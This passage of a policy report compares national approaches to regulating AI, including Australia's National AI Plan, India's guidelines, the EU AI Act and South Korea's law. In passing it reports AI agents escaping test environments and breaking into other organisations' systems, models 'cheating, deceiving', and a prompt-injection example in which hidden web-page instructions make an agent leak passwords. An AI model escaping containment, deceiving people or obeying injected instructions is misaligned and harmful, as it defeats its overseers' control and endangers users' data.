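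- A law applies, but AI makes it harder to establish who is liable.

It objected that the guardrails ignored what existing law already did, and that their threshold for general-purpose models could catch common tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. It also objected that they regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, when what matters is whether people are harmed.

The commission also expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over ten years, though with considerable uncertainty, and feared that an untested law would deter companies from adopting AI. Since Australia imports most of its AI, the commission thought the country should generally follow international rules, but it found no international consensus. By its count, countries and American states with broad AI laws produced 35% of the OECD's economic output, those with narrow laws 16%, and those with none in force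 49%. The last group included Britain. The commission recorded a British bill before Parliament, but it was a private member's bill that the government had not adopted.

This approach works well for uses of AI that a regulator already understands. It is weaker for risks in the models themselves, because the commission would assign each analysis to the agency that knows the relevant use, and would consider AI-specific rules only for particular uses. It is unclear which agency would analyse a model that escapes from a test environment. The commission accepted elsewhere that technology-neutral law is sometimes not enough. Australia requires imported car models to meet detailed design rules, for example, because general law would not adequately address design defects. A general-purpose model is also an imported product that may have defects, and the commission did not explain why it should be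 treated differently.

The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, suggested a quick gap analysis alongside the work on guardrails. The commission replied that this would have meant designing the guardrails without knowing how they fitted with other laws. That is a good reason to finish the analyses quickly, but by December 2025 the commission could name only three completed reviews, by the health department, the Treasury and the TGA. It recommended the TGA's review as a template. The TGA had found its law "largely appropriate" for AI but left many questions about definitions and responsibilities to further review.

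### The National AI Plan

On 2 December 2025 Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, published the National AI Plan. Under the plan, existing laws would remain the "foundation" for dealing with AI risks and Australia would have no standalone AI law, according to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025).

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the part of the plan about risk, gives the government's reasons. The government considered Australia's existing laws strong and mostly independent of the technology involved, and it said regulators knew their own fields. It expected targeted changes to let it respond quickly and familiar laws to give businesses certainty. Ministers promised to intervene if more regulation proved necessary. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported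 that responses to the guardrails consultation had also helped shape the plan.

Australia's online safety regulator provides the best evidence for this position. Under a 2021 law, internet companies draft codes on illegal and restricted material, and the eSafety Commissioner can write a binding standard if a code isn't good enough. The commissioner registered the search engine code only after the industry had changed it to cover generative AI. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' guardrails paper, she also registered a standard in 2024 that placed duties on the riskiest consumer services and on platforms that distribute open-source models. An existing regulator had therefore imposed duties on some companies further up the supply chain without an AI act. But the law is about illegal and restricted content, so it would not help the TGA deal with a faulty triage model,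 or help anyone deal with a model that is good at cyberattacks.

### An institute inside the industry department

The plan's main new body was Australia's AI Safety Institute, which received A$29.9 million and is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institute aims to analyse and test new AI models and applications, help regulators and agencies respond to risks and harms, and shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests.

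The government gave the institute a wider remit than the UK institute has had since 2025. It would study both "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and training, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses an AI system. It would also share its technical findings with regulators, who would report gaps in the law back to it. This resembles the register of uncovered risks that DSIT had planned for its central team, though the plan set no deadline for ministers to respond to gaps that regulators reported.

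The Australian institute has its own technical staff and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber intelligence, and CSIRO, the national science agency. It has memoranda of understanding with frontier developers, so its access depends on their cooperation, as the UK institute's does. Australian researchers have also joined other countries' institutes in testing how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud.

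The institute can advise regulators on compliance, but it cannot hold back a product. Some people expected much more, including Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, who told the IAPP that it would help ensure AI products complied with Australian law before they went on the market. The plan describes the institute's advice as independent, although the institute belongs to the department that promotes the AI industry. The UK institute, which is part of DSIT, has the same problem.

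The Australian institute's budget is small. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, puts it at A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7.4 million a year. She puts Singapore's institute at around A$11 million a year and Canada's at about A$10 million. The UK institute's £66 million is well over ten times Australia's annual budget. With that budget, the Australian institute can join other countries' tests and explain the results to Australian regulators, but it could hardly test every major model itself while also helping regulators judge products in their own fields.

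By July 2026 Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, was running the institute. It was working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on what happens when AI agents interact without supervision. It was also working with CSIRO on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on their users' goals and values. Conroy planned to work on immediate harms too, especially to marginalised people.

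### Which approach gives more certainty?

Husic opposed the plan's approach before ministers announced it. According to Brookes's *Treasury ‘hard heads’ holding back tech sector*, he wanted an AI act to build public confidence and blamed "hard heads" in the Treasury for holding back the technology sector. The newspaper report *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation* quoted him criticising a "Whac-A-Mole regulatory approach" and asking for a solid framework "up front". His complaint applies most to general-purpose models, since several regulators may each have to deal with the same fault in different products.

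The Lowy Institute, the Sydney think tank where Ayres launched the plan, published a commentary that called reliance on old laws "a structural gamble" and argued that the minister had not explained how the government would manage risks that affect privacy, competition, employment and national security at the same time. In March 2025, Rosie Evans, a senior investigator at Australia's competition regulator, one of the bodies the government was relying on, had also doubted that Australia could regulate AI coherently without an enforceable regime for it.

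The most detailed criticism came from Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), legal researchers at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, they counted at least 21 federal and state policies on governments' own use of AI. Courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law, and the government had scrapped its plan for an advisory body of AI experts. Australia had abandoned the guardrails around the start of President Trump's second term, and the researchers asked whether it would change course again if a new American president took office in 2029.

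Both sides therefore appealed to certainty. The Productivity Commission was right that a new act would leave companies unsure of their duties until regulators and courts had interpreted it. But existing law is also uncertain when nobody has tested it on AI, and that uncertainty may last longer because it ends only when someone with enough money brings a case. Companies can still plan better if they know no AI act is coming than if they expect one and don't know what it will contain, but the lack of test cases matters more to the people AI harms.

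The conservative opposition welcomed the plan's lack of an AI act, while David Shoebridge of the Greens called the plan a "toothless tiger", according to Region (2025). Nicholas Davis of the Human Technology Institute liked the plan's direction but told the news agency AAP that the government urgently needed to act on privacy reform (Crivellaro, *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*).

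Ministers soon sounded more worried. In July 2026 Charlton warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", and Weatherall mentioned reports that the government might change its approach.

### India's division of work

India arrived at a similar design without a change of minister. An advisory group set up in 2023 produced a draft that drew more than 2,500 submissions. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, then wrote the final version, the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee concluded that the risks did not yet require a separate AI law. Sector regulators would regulate applications of AI but not the underlying technology.

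The committee took its seven principles from a sector regulator, the Reserve Bank of India. A panel set up by the central bank had written them for finance in August 2025, and the committee adapted them for every field. In Britain, central government had written the principles and asked regulators to apply them. One of the Indian principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which means preferring responsible innovation to caution, all else being equal. The committee also advised regulators to avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless necessary.

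It divided the work between four kinds of body, with the electronics and IT ministry in overall charge:

- A small, permanent AI Governance Group would set policy. It would coordinate ministries and regulators, look for gaps in the law, and issue guidelines to make sure that companies answer for breaking it.
- A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group on new AI capabilities, risks, foreign rules and diplomacy.
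- The AI Safety Institute would test AI systems, draft standards and testing methods, train officials and represent India in the international network. It would send the group risk assessments and updates on whether companies were complying.
- Sector regulators would write the rules for their fields, supervise companies, handle complaints and enforce the law. In finance, for example, this would fall to the Reserve Bank and the finance ministry.

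The Indian institute has a wider role than the British one because the committee wanted bodies such as the institute to publish guidance on how existing laws apply to AI. In Britain, the ICO and the MHRA do this for the laws they enforce. Guidance from one expert body could be clearer and more consistent, but a company might follow it and then find that its regulator reads the law differently.

Companies would start with voluntary commitments, encouraged by access to regulatory sandboxes, certificates and technical help. As the industry matured, the government could make some of these commitments compulsory and have sector regulators enforce them. The committee wanted evidence of real harm to guide that choice, so it proposed a national database of AI incidents. Regulators and other authorised bodies could keep local databases in a common format that would feed the national one. Companies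 could report their own failures without the threat of penalties. Individuals seeking redress would use a separate complaints process.

Such a national database could help with faults that cross sectors, because it could show that a hospital, a benefits office and an insurer had all reported problems with the same model. But it depends on companies reporting honestly, and protection from penalties removes only one of their reasons not to report. The committee's plan schedules preparations for the database in the first phase and its operation in the second.

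### Regulators without a seat

The government created the coordinating body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, on 13 April 2026. The committee had suggested that the government's principal scientific adviser chair it and that its members include the Reserve Bank and the telecoms, competition, securities and data protection regulators. The order, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), made the electronics minister chair and listed ten members, none from a regulator. The group's first task is still to coordinate policy across ministries and sector regulators, but it also gained economic tasks, including sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" and assessing their effects on jobs.

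Days later the ministry set up the expert committee to advise the group on regulation and international negotiations, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). Nadkarni's column *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the committee's members include academics and representatives of trade associations for software companies and hardware makers. The structure therefore formally includes AI companies' representatives but not the regulators who supervise companies, and the column noted public concern about the regulators' absence.

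Ministers can still consult regulators informally, and a group of 15 or 20 might have found it harder to decide. But the regulators would have brought cases that show where existing law fails, and without them the group depends on ministries to pass such cases on.

The institute's position was also unsettled. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government explainer from February, still recommended giving the institute adequate resources.

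India has more binding law on AI than the guidelines might suggest. Since 20 February 2026, rules under its main internet law have required online platforms to detect, label and restrict harmful AI-generated content. Courts have also used older law against deepfakes. In April the Delhi High Court barred defendants from using AI to imitate the film star Allu Arjun, and the Bombay High Court indicated that it would protect another actor, Kartik Aaryan. These cases show that existing law can work quickly for a famous person with good lawyers, but they are little evidence of how well it protects a schoolgirl whose classmates have made a deepfake of her.

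### Japan, Singapore, Canada and the United States

Four other countries combined existing regulators with a safety institute. The table describes their national arrangements at the start of 2026.

| Country | Who regulates uses | Who tests models | What is voluntary | Which body coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Existing ministries and regulators | The Japanese institute, which also writes guidance on evaluation | Nearly all AI-specific rules; the 2025 AI law has no penalties | A strategy headquarters led by the Prime Minister |
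| Singapore | Existing regulators, such as the Monetary Authority in finance | An institute based at a university; companies also test their own products with government tools | National AI frameworks and use of the testing tools | The digital ministry and its infocomm agency |
| Canada | Existing federal and provincial regulators | The Canadian institute, working with publicly funded researchers | A 2023 code for developers of generative AI | The federal industry department |
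| United States | Federal agencies, plus states with their own AI laws | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under agreements with developers | Federal testing and the national framework for managing AI risk | The White House |

Countries with similar rows in the table reached these positions for different reasons and rely on them to different degrees. Canada ended up with existing regulators because its general AI bill lapsed. The Indian committee's overview of foreign laws, published ten months after the lapse, still described the bill as before Parliament. A government that copies a design from such an overview may be copying one that no longer exists.

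Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 and Australia has none, but the two countries differ less in practice than this suggests. Australia's Productivity Commission counted Japan among countries with AI-specific legislation, but found that the law appeared to impose minimal responsibilities and had no enforcement measures. The law therefore gives Japanese companies few new duties, though it does create a coordinating government body under the prime minister. In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner can enforce online safety standards on some AI services, so companies there are more tightly regulated on that subject than companies in Japan.

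Singapore has gone furthest in testing AI systems in the settings where they are used. According to the Government of India, its AI Verify toolkit and a similar project for finance called Veritas let organisations check the fairness and transparency of systems they use. The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked the UK institute and British regulators to do similar work. A bank can use these tools to learn whether its lending system treats groups differently. But the bank chooses whether to run the tests, so companies with the most to hide are the least likely to run them.

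The United States fits the pattern least well because some of its states have passed their own AI laws. The federal institute only tests and advises, and ministers elsewhere have often cited American restraint to justify their own. But by the end of 2025, Colorado had passed a broad AI law, and California, Texas and Utah had passed narrower ones. President Trump ordered federal officials in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

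California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is the law most relevant to frontier AI. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, where most of the leading American developers are based. The European Union and South Korea had passed broad AI laws by then, but no national government in the table had placed comparable duties on frontier developers, and neither had Australia, India or Britain.

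## The European Union and South Korea build AI-specific law and authorities, 2024 to 2026

The European Union (EU) and South Korea both adopted broad AI laws in 2024. The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August that year, is the main alternative to the British and Australian design. It created one new office, mainly for AI models, and left most uses of AI to national authorities, many of which already regulated something else. It did not create a single AI regulator, though people sometimes describe it that way.

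### Who supervises what

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and puts the heaviest duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. One group is AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices. The other is AI for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. Chatbots have a lighter duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and most other systems have no new duties.

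The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

*Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin, 2026), calls the EU's system a "hybrid enforcement model". Only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on models. For AI systems, each member country must name two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that check high-risk products before sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale, and can demand documents and source code, order corrections and impose fines.

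The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this division in July 2026. The AI Office now also supervises an AI system if the same corporate group built both the system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. It therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that a small company built on OpenAI's model. National authorities still supervise AI systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and courts, and some in policing and finance, whoever built the model. If Google sold a triage assistant that ran on Gemini, a national authority would supervise it.

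A national authority that suspects a breach by a system the AI Office supervises can ask the office to investigate. The office has four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't.

Of the four designs in the first section, this is closest to existing regulators plus a frontier regulator, except that the AI Office handles both testing and enforcement.

### Spain built an agency and most countries did not

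The Act let each country choose its own authorities, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks these choices, reported in June 2026 that they varied widely. Cyprus gave every role to its communications regulator. Finland spread the work among existing bodies, including its energy and medicines regulators. Ireland named 15 existing bodies and planned a national AI office to coordinate them, and the Dutch government proposed ten sector authorities. Germany, Sweden, Portugal and Romania planned to put a regulator that already handled telecoms in the lead. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) had found a similar split in countries' early plans, with central notifying authorities and market surveillance shared among many bodies.

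Spain is the clearest exception. In 2023, before the AI Act was final, it set up the autonomous Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency under the digital ministry. The agency is Spain's point of contact for the Act and one of its market surveillance authorities, but it shares supervision of AI with sector authorities. Under a draft law, a directorate of the ministry would be the notifying authority. Parliament had not passed that law by June 2026, and in spring 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed the agency's role as awaiting final adoption. Poland plans a new commission for AI, which would make it the other main exception.

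### A medical device under two laws

Suppose the vendor of the triage assistant sells it to a public hospital in Finland. EU device law would almost certainly require a check by a notified body, the EU's equivalent of a British Approved Body. The AI Act treats AI devices that need such a check as high-risk. The assistant is also high-risk under the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage.

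Under the Omnibus, the vendor follows the device procedure, and the notified body adds the AI Act's requirements to the same assessment.

| Stage | Medical device law | AI Act | Effect on the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Clinical evidence, risk management, instructions | Training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, security | One assessment covers both |
| Company processes | A quality system | A quality system that covers AI | It may run one system for both |
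| After a fault | Report deaths and serious injuries | Report breaches of fundamental rights | It may owe two reports on one event |
| Underlying model | No duty on a developer that makes no medical claim | Developer must supply documents and agree on technical access | It has a legal right to information |

Device law and the AI Act both require risk management, documentation and quality control, so the vendor has to work out where one set of paperwork will satisfy both. The AI Act also adds duties, such as examining training data for bias, whereas a notified body applying device law alone might accept good average results. In the British version of this example, the EHRC would probably become involved only after someone complained.

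To look for bias, the vendor may need data on patients' ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The Omnibus lets companies use such data for this purpose if other data would not work, subject to strict security and deletion rules. In the car insurance example, British regulators had to settle the same question themselves. The EU legislature settled much of it, which no agreement between regulators could have done.

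The AI Act also narrows the gap between the vendor and the model's developer. In Britain, the vendor can rely only on its contract if a new version of the model starts ranking chest pain too low. In the EU, the two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking that duty. The AI Office has opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report its developer. But the office watches for systemic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a weakness in medical judgement may break none of the rules on models. The Finnish medicines agency would still have to act mainly against the vendor.

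The hospital must also keep the assistant's logs, assess its effects on patients' rights and have trained staff oversee it. Under the Omnibus, the rights assessment can refer to the hospital's existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. If the assistant ranked one ethnic group too low, an equality body could obtain the AI Act documentation through the market surveillance authority.

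The high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The assistant belongs to both groups, and the amended text is not explicit about which date applies to it, so a cautious vendor would work to the earlier one. Devices already on sale are exempt until their design changes significantly, though products meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The vendor would therefore have to judge whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

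### Late authorities and a postponed law

Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. By March 2026 the Commission had listed contact points for eight of the 27 countries, and three of those were still provisional in the spring. The Future of Life Institute counted nine countries with both authorities in place in June, 12 with partial arrangements and six with none.

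In November, 16 countries still had not met the obligation, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper report. Six had named no authority, and ten had made a choice that still needed formal approval. The six included Hungary, which the Future of Life Institute had counted as settled because of a 2025 decree, so the figures depend on what counts as a designation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to take formal action against the late countries.

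These delays are weaker evidence against new agencies than they appear, because several of the late countries, including France and Germany, planned to use existing regulators. They avoided the work of building an agency but still needed a law to extend those regulators' powers, and that took time.

Technical standards were late as well. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement, but without standards it has to interpret broad duties itself. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, also found slow progress on guidelines and on interpretations that several sectors could share.

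The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, citing the missing standards and authorities. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. It postponed the rules for sensitive uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year.

Raposo argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and had only bought time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the postponement left most of those demands in place. The Omnibus did make one larger change, for machinery, as the EU moves partly back to sector law for products. The Commission will write AI requirements into the machinery law, and machine makers will follow that law instead of most of the AI Act. The Commission had proposed a similar move for medical devices in December 2025. It must also decide by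 August 2027 where other product laws already protect people well enough to remove some AI Act duties.

The postponement matters most where no sector regulator exists. The triage assistant must pass a device check regardless of the AI Act, but a tool that ranks job applicants faces no such check. The Act's high-risk duties for that tool are now due in December 2027, and until then applicants in the EU are in much the same position as British ones.

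Expertise also varies between national authorities, and the Act tries to pool some of it. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities. Countries may have to pay for the panel's help, which is awkward because the poorest authorities are likely to need it most. The European AI Board, with one representative from each country, helps national authorities share knowledge, but it can only advise and coordinate.

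### Powers over model developers

The EU's clearest gain is in its powers over the companies that build models. These companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

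The AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent binding requests about safety, security and outside evaluation to some developers, which it did not name. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. If the answers are not good enough, it can evaluate the model.

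Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, confirmed in October that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The two companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. The Commission had their replies by 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the replies.

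Within four months, the AI Office had gone from sending its first binding questions to being close to opening a formal case. But the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, and the whole AI Office had about 125 staff in October. The UK institute has a technical staff of similar size and no rules to enforce. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The Omnibus says the office will get "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

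The EU also had trouble getting access to models. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, it took months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls. The UK institute received the model in April under a voluntary agreement. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Commission could not enforce its demands until August, but an EU official conceded that the problem could recur.

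The AI Office will also have to choose which of the risks it covers to prioritize. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported that Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement effort on cyberattacks and loss of control. She wanted equal attention to fundamental rights. In 2025, the UK institute's remit narrowed in the way she warned against. The AI Office has a statutory duty that makes the same change harder, but a unit of 36 people could still neglect rights in practice.

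### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The planned cases depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* points out that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. However, that phrase refers to trials that a company deliberately runs in real settings, so it does not clearly cover an agent that was supposed to stay in a closed environment.

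Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argued that the rules do not cover the testing phase and leave Europeans "unprotected". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, disagreed, saying the Commission could enforce the law against any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, another official took a slightly different position, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market.

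Under both versions of the Commission's view, two developers could run equally careless tests, and only the one whose model happened to escape would be answerable. A duty that starts after the escape does little to make developers build better test environments.

Another argument avoids this problem. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) explains that developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks from development as well as use. On this reading, a company that sells such models in the EU must manage the dangers of its internal testing at all times, and an escape is evidence that it managed them badly. The people who described the planned cases to Bloomberg gave a similar reason. The argument looks stronger for a model already on the market. One of the two models in OpenAI's July incident was Sol, its flagship at the time, which was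 apparently already on sale.

The developers can answer that the exemption is explicit, and that legislators included it to keep regulators out of laboratories. If the EU's Court of Justice agreed, the Commission would have strong powers over released models and few over unreleased ones. Europe would then have some of the same gap in oversight as Britain, even though it has a regulator for developers.

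Another gap after release concerns agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) found in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that only model developers have to address the risk of misuse, while companies that build agents on those models have only general cybersecurity duties. For example, someone who hides instructions in a web page can make an agent leak its user's passwords, and the agent's builder is often best placed to prevent this.

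### South Korea puts a ministry in charge

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The country has no separate AI regulator. The Ministry of Science and ICT writes the detailed rules, advises companies on whether their systems count as "high-impact", investigates breaches and can order a company to correct or suspend a service.

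High-impact AI includes systems used in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. Companies must manage the risks, have a person oversee the system and tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI. The ministry set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations for extra safety duties, ten times the EU's figure. When the law took effect, the ministry said that no existing model met all the conditions for those duties.

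South Korea's sector regulators keep their existing roles. The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety still approves medical devices, and a device maker that meets certain duties under medical product law is treated as meeting the matching duties in the AI Basic Act. A Korean triage assistant would therefore have one main regulator, much as it would in Finland.

The law also gives the science ministry a legal basis for running a safety institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics and telecoms research centre. The institute analyses risks, develops tests and works with other countries' institutes, while the ministry makes the decisions. Labour had planned a similar arrangement in Britain, with a statutory institute that was not a regulator. But the South Korean ministry promotes the AI industry, enforces the rules and oversees the institute, so the institute has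 no independent body to which it can report unwelcome test results.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), which a large developer would hardly notice. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to limit investigations during that time to serious cases, such as those involving deaths. That gave small companies time to adjust, but it means the first year provides evidence mainly about guidance and almost none about enforcement.

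### What a new authority adds

A new agency seems to add little for products that a capable regulator already checks. The useful changes for the triage assistant came from new legal duties on training data and on the model's supplier. Finland chose its medicines agency to enforce the Act for medical devices. Britain could similarly give the MHRA new powers and more staff without creating an AI agency.

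The case for an AI-specific authority is stronger for uses that nobody routinely checks, such as recruitment software. Spain's agency, or a lead authority elsewhere, could take these on without displacing a specialist regulator. There is no evidence yet of how well that works, because the relevant duties don't apply until December 2027.

It is strongest for models. No medicines or finance regulator had authority over developers as such, so the AI Office filled a gap without taking much authority from existing regulators. The office's weaknesses are its small staff and its place inside the Commission, which also wants Europe to adopt AI faster. Benifei called for the office to be operationally independent, and in September Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reported calls for a separate European agency.

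Some of the EU's trouble comes from having 27 governments apply the same law. A single country would not need 27 sets of designations or a board to keep them consistent, so it should expect fewer delays than the EU had. Its smaller market would also give it less leverage over American developers.

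## How an institute's findings reach a regulator, 2020 to mid-2026

The EU's AI Office can act on its own evaluation of a model. Britain and Australia have given evaluation and enforcement to separate bodies, so an institute's finding has little effect until a body with legal powers learns of it and uses it. A finding can reach a regulator through a standing forum, a written agreement, staff on loan, a joint statement or publication. By mid-2026 the UK institute had used several of these routes to reach financial regulators, but no safety institute appears to have published an interface agreement with a sector regulator.

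### Forums, staff and publication

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is Britain's best-known forum for regulators. The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom founded it in July 2020, and the FCA joined the next year. Its members publish a joint work plan each year and do research together, for example on how to audit algorithms. The forum has no legal powers, and each member decides its own cases under its own statute. In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended giving it a statutory basis, but it remains voluntary.

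In April 2024 the forum began a one-year trial of a joint advice service, the AI and Digital Hub. A company with a new product could send in a question and get one informal answer, if the question concerned at least two of the four members. The car insurer in the earlier example could have asked about its prices and its customers' data together. But the answer would have left out discrimination, the hardest part, because the EHRC is not a member. The service would have been even less useful to the vendor of the triage assistant, because the MHRA is not a member either.

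The forum helps companies that need consistent answers from several regulators. An institute instead has findings and must work out which regulators should receive them. The UK institute is not a member of the forum, nor are several regulators that could use its results, such as the Bank of England and the MHRA.

Finance has a more practical forum, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. The Bank of England runs it jointly with UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Banks, regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) use it to prepare for events that could interrupt payments or trading. The group existed long before AI models became a concern, so in 2026 the institute could join a group whose members already knew each other.

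Findings can also reach a regulator through staff exchanges. Test results usually need interpreting, and someone who has worked at both an institute and a regulator can explain what a result does and doesn't imply. So far, the published arrangements are between institutes. The British and American institutes agreed to exchange experts in 2024, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The British and Australian governments signed a similar memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will share what they learn about frontier AI, do joint research and perhaps exchange staff.

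The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists much the same aims and does not mention regulators. A British result could therefore reach Canberra quickly but still need some other arrangement to reach the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which would have to deal with a faulty triage assistant. The agreement is still valuable to a small institute because it gives Australia results it could not afford to produce.

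Publishing findings takes the fewest resources and reaches the most people. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, used the UK institute's published scores in a bulletin on cyber risk. The bulletin gave one model's pass rate on the hardest tasks as 68.6%, while the institute's first report had given 73%. The difference is minor, but a central bank that relies on published scores has to notice such discrepancies itself. The institute also withholds its most sensitive findings, which may be the ones a regulator most needs.

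### Two agreements that come close

Two British agreements from 2023, both involving the ICO, show what an interface agreement with a safety institute might contain. The ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with the NCSC is the more useful of the two, because the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has much in common with a safety institute. It gives technical advice, learns companies' secrets and leaves enforcement to others.

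The other is the ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, signed that December. Neither agreement creates legal obligations. The centre was part of DSIT, as the institute is, and had no separate legal identity, so DSIT would have had to sign any binding agreement.

| Subject | ICO and NCSC | ICO and Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice | The NCSC reminds a hacked company of its duty to report, but does not report for it. The ICO passes on certain incidents | The centre tells the ICO about suspected breaches of data law, at its discretion |
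| Speed | No deadlines | "Timely" exchange and quarterly senior meetings |
| Companies' confidences | The NCSC shares nothing from a hacked company without its consent | Each side checks that the law allows disclosure |
| Secret material | The ICO may limit it to named or security-cleared staff | The sender marks it, and the recipient reports any wrongful disclosure without delay |
| Publicity | The two agree announcements beforehand where practicable | Each consults the other before passing information on |
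| Use in enforcement | The NCSC advises and the ICO decides | The ICO consults the centre before using its information in a case |
| Disagreement | They discuss it; the NCSC may stop supporting an ICO framework that departs from its own | No procedure beyond named contacts |
| Review | Every two years | Every two years |

A third agreement, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) with the ICO, is directly between DSIT and the regulator. Published in January, it recognises the ICO's independence and is also unenforceable. It covers how government protects people's information, so it gives the institute no way to pass the regulator a finding about a model.

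### What an institute's agreement would need

The clause on when to alert a regulator is the hardest to copy. The centre was to alert the ICO when it found a suspected breach of data law. But a model's hacking ability usually breaches no law, so an institute with the same clause would have nothing to report. Its agreement would have to list capabilities and faults instead, and each regulator would need to say in advance which ones matter to it. The Bank of England, for example, might ask to be told when a model completes a certain kind of simulated attack.

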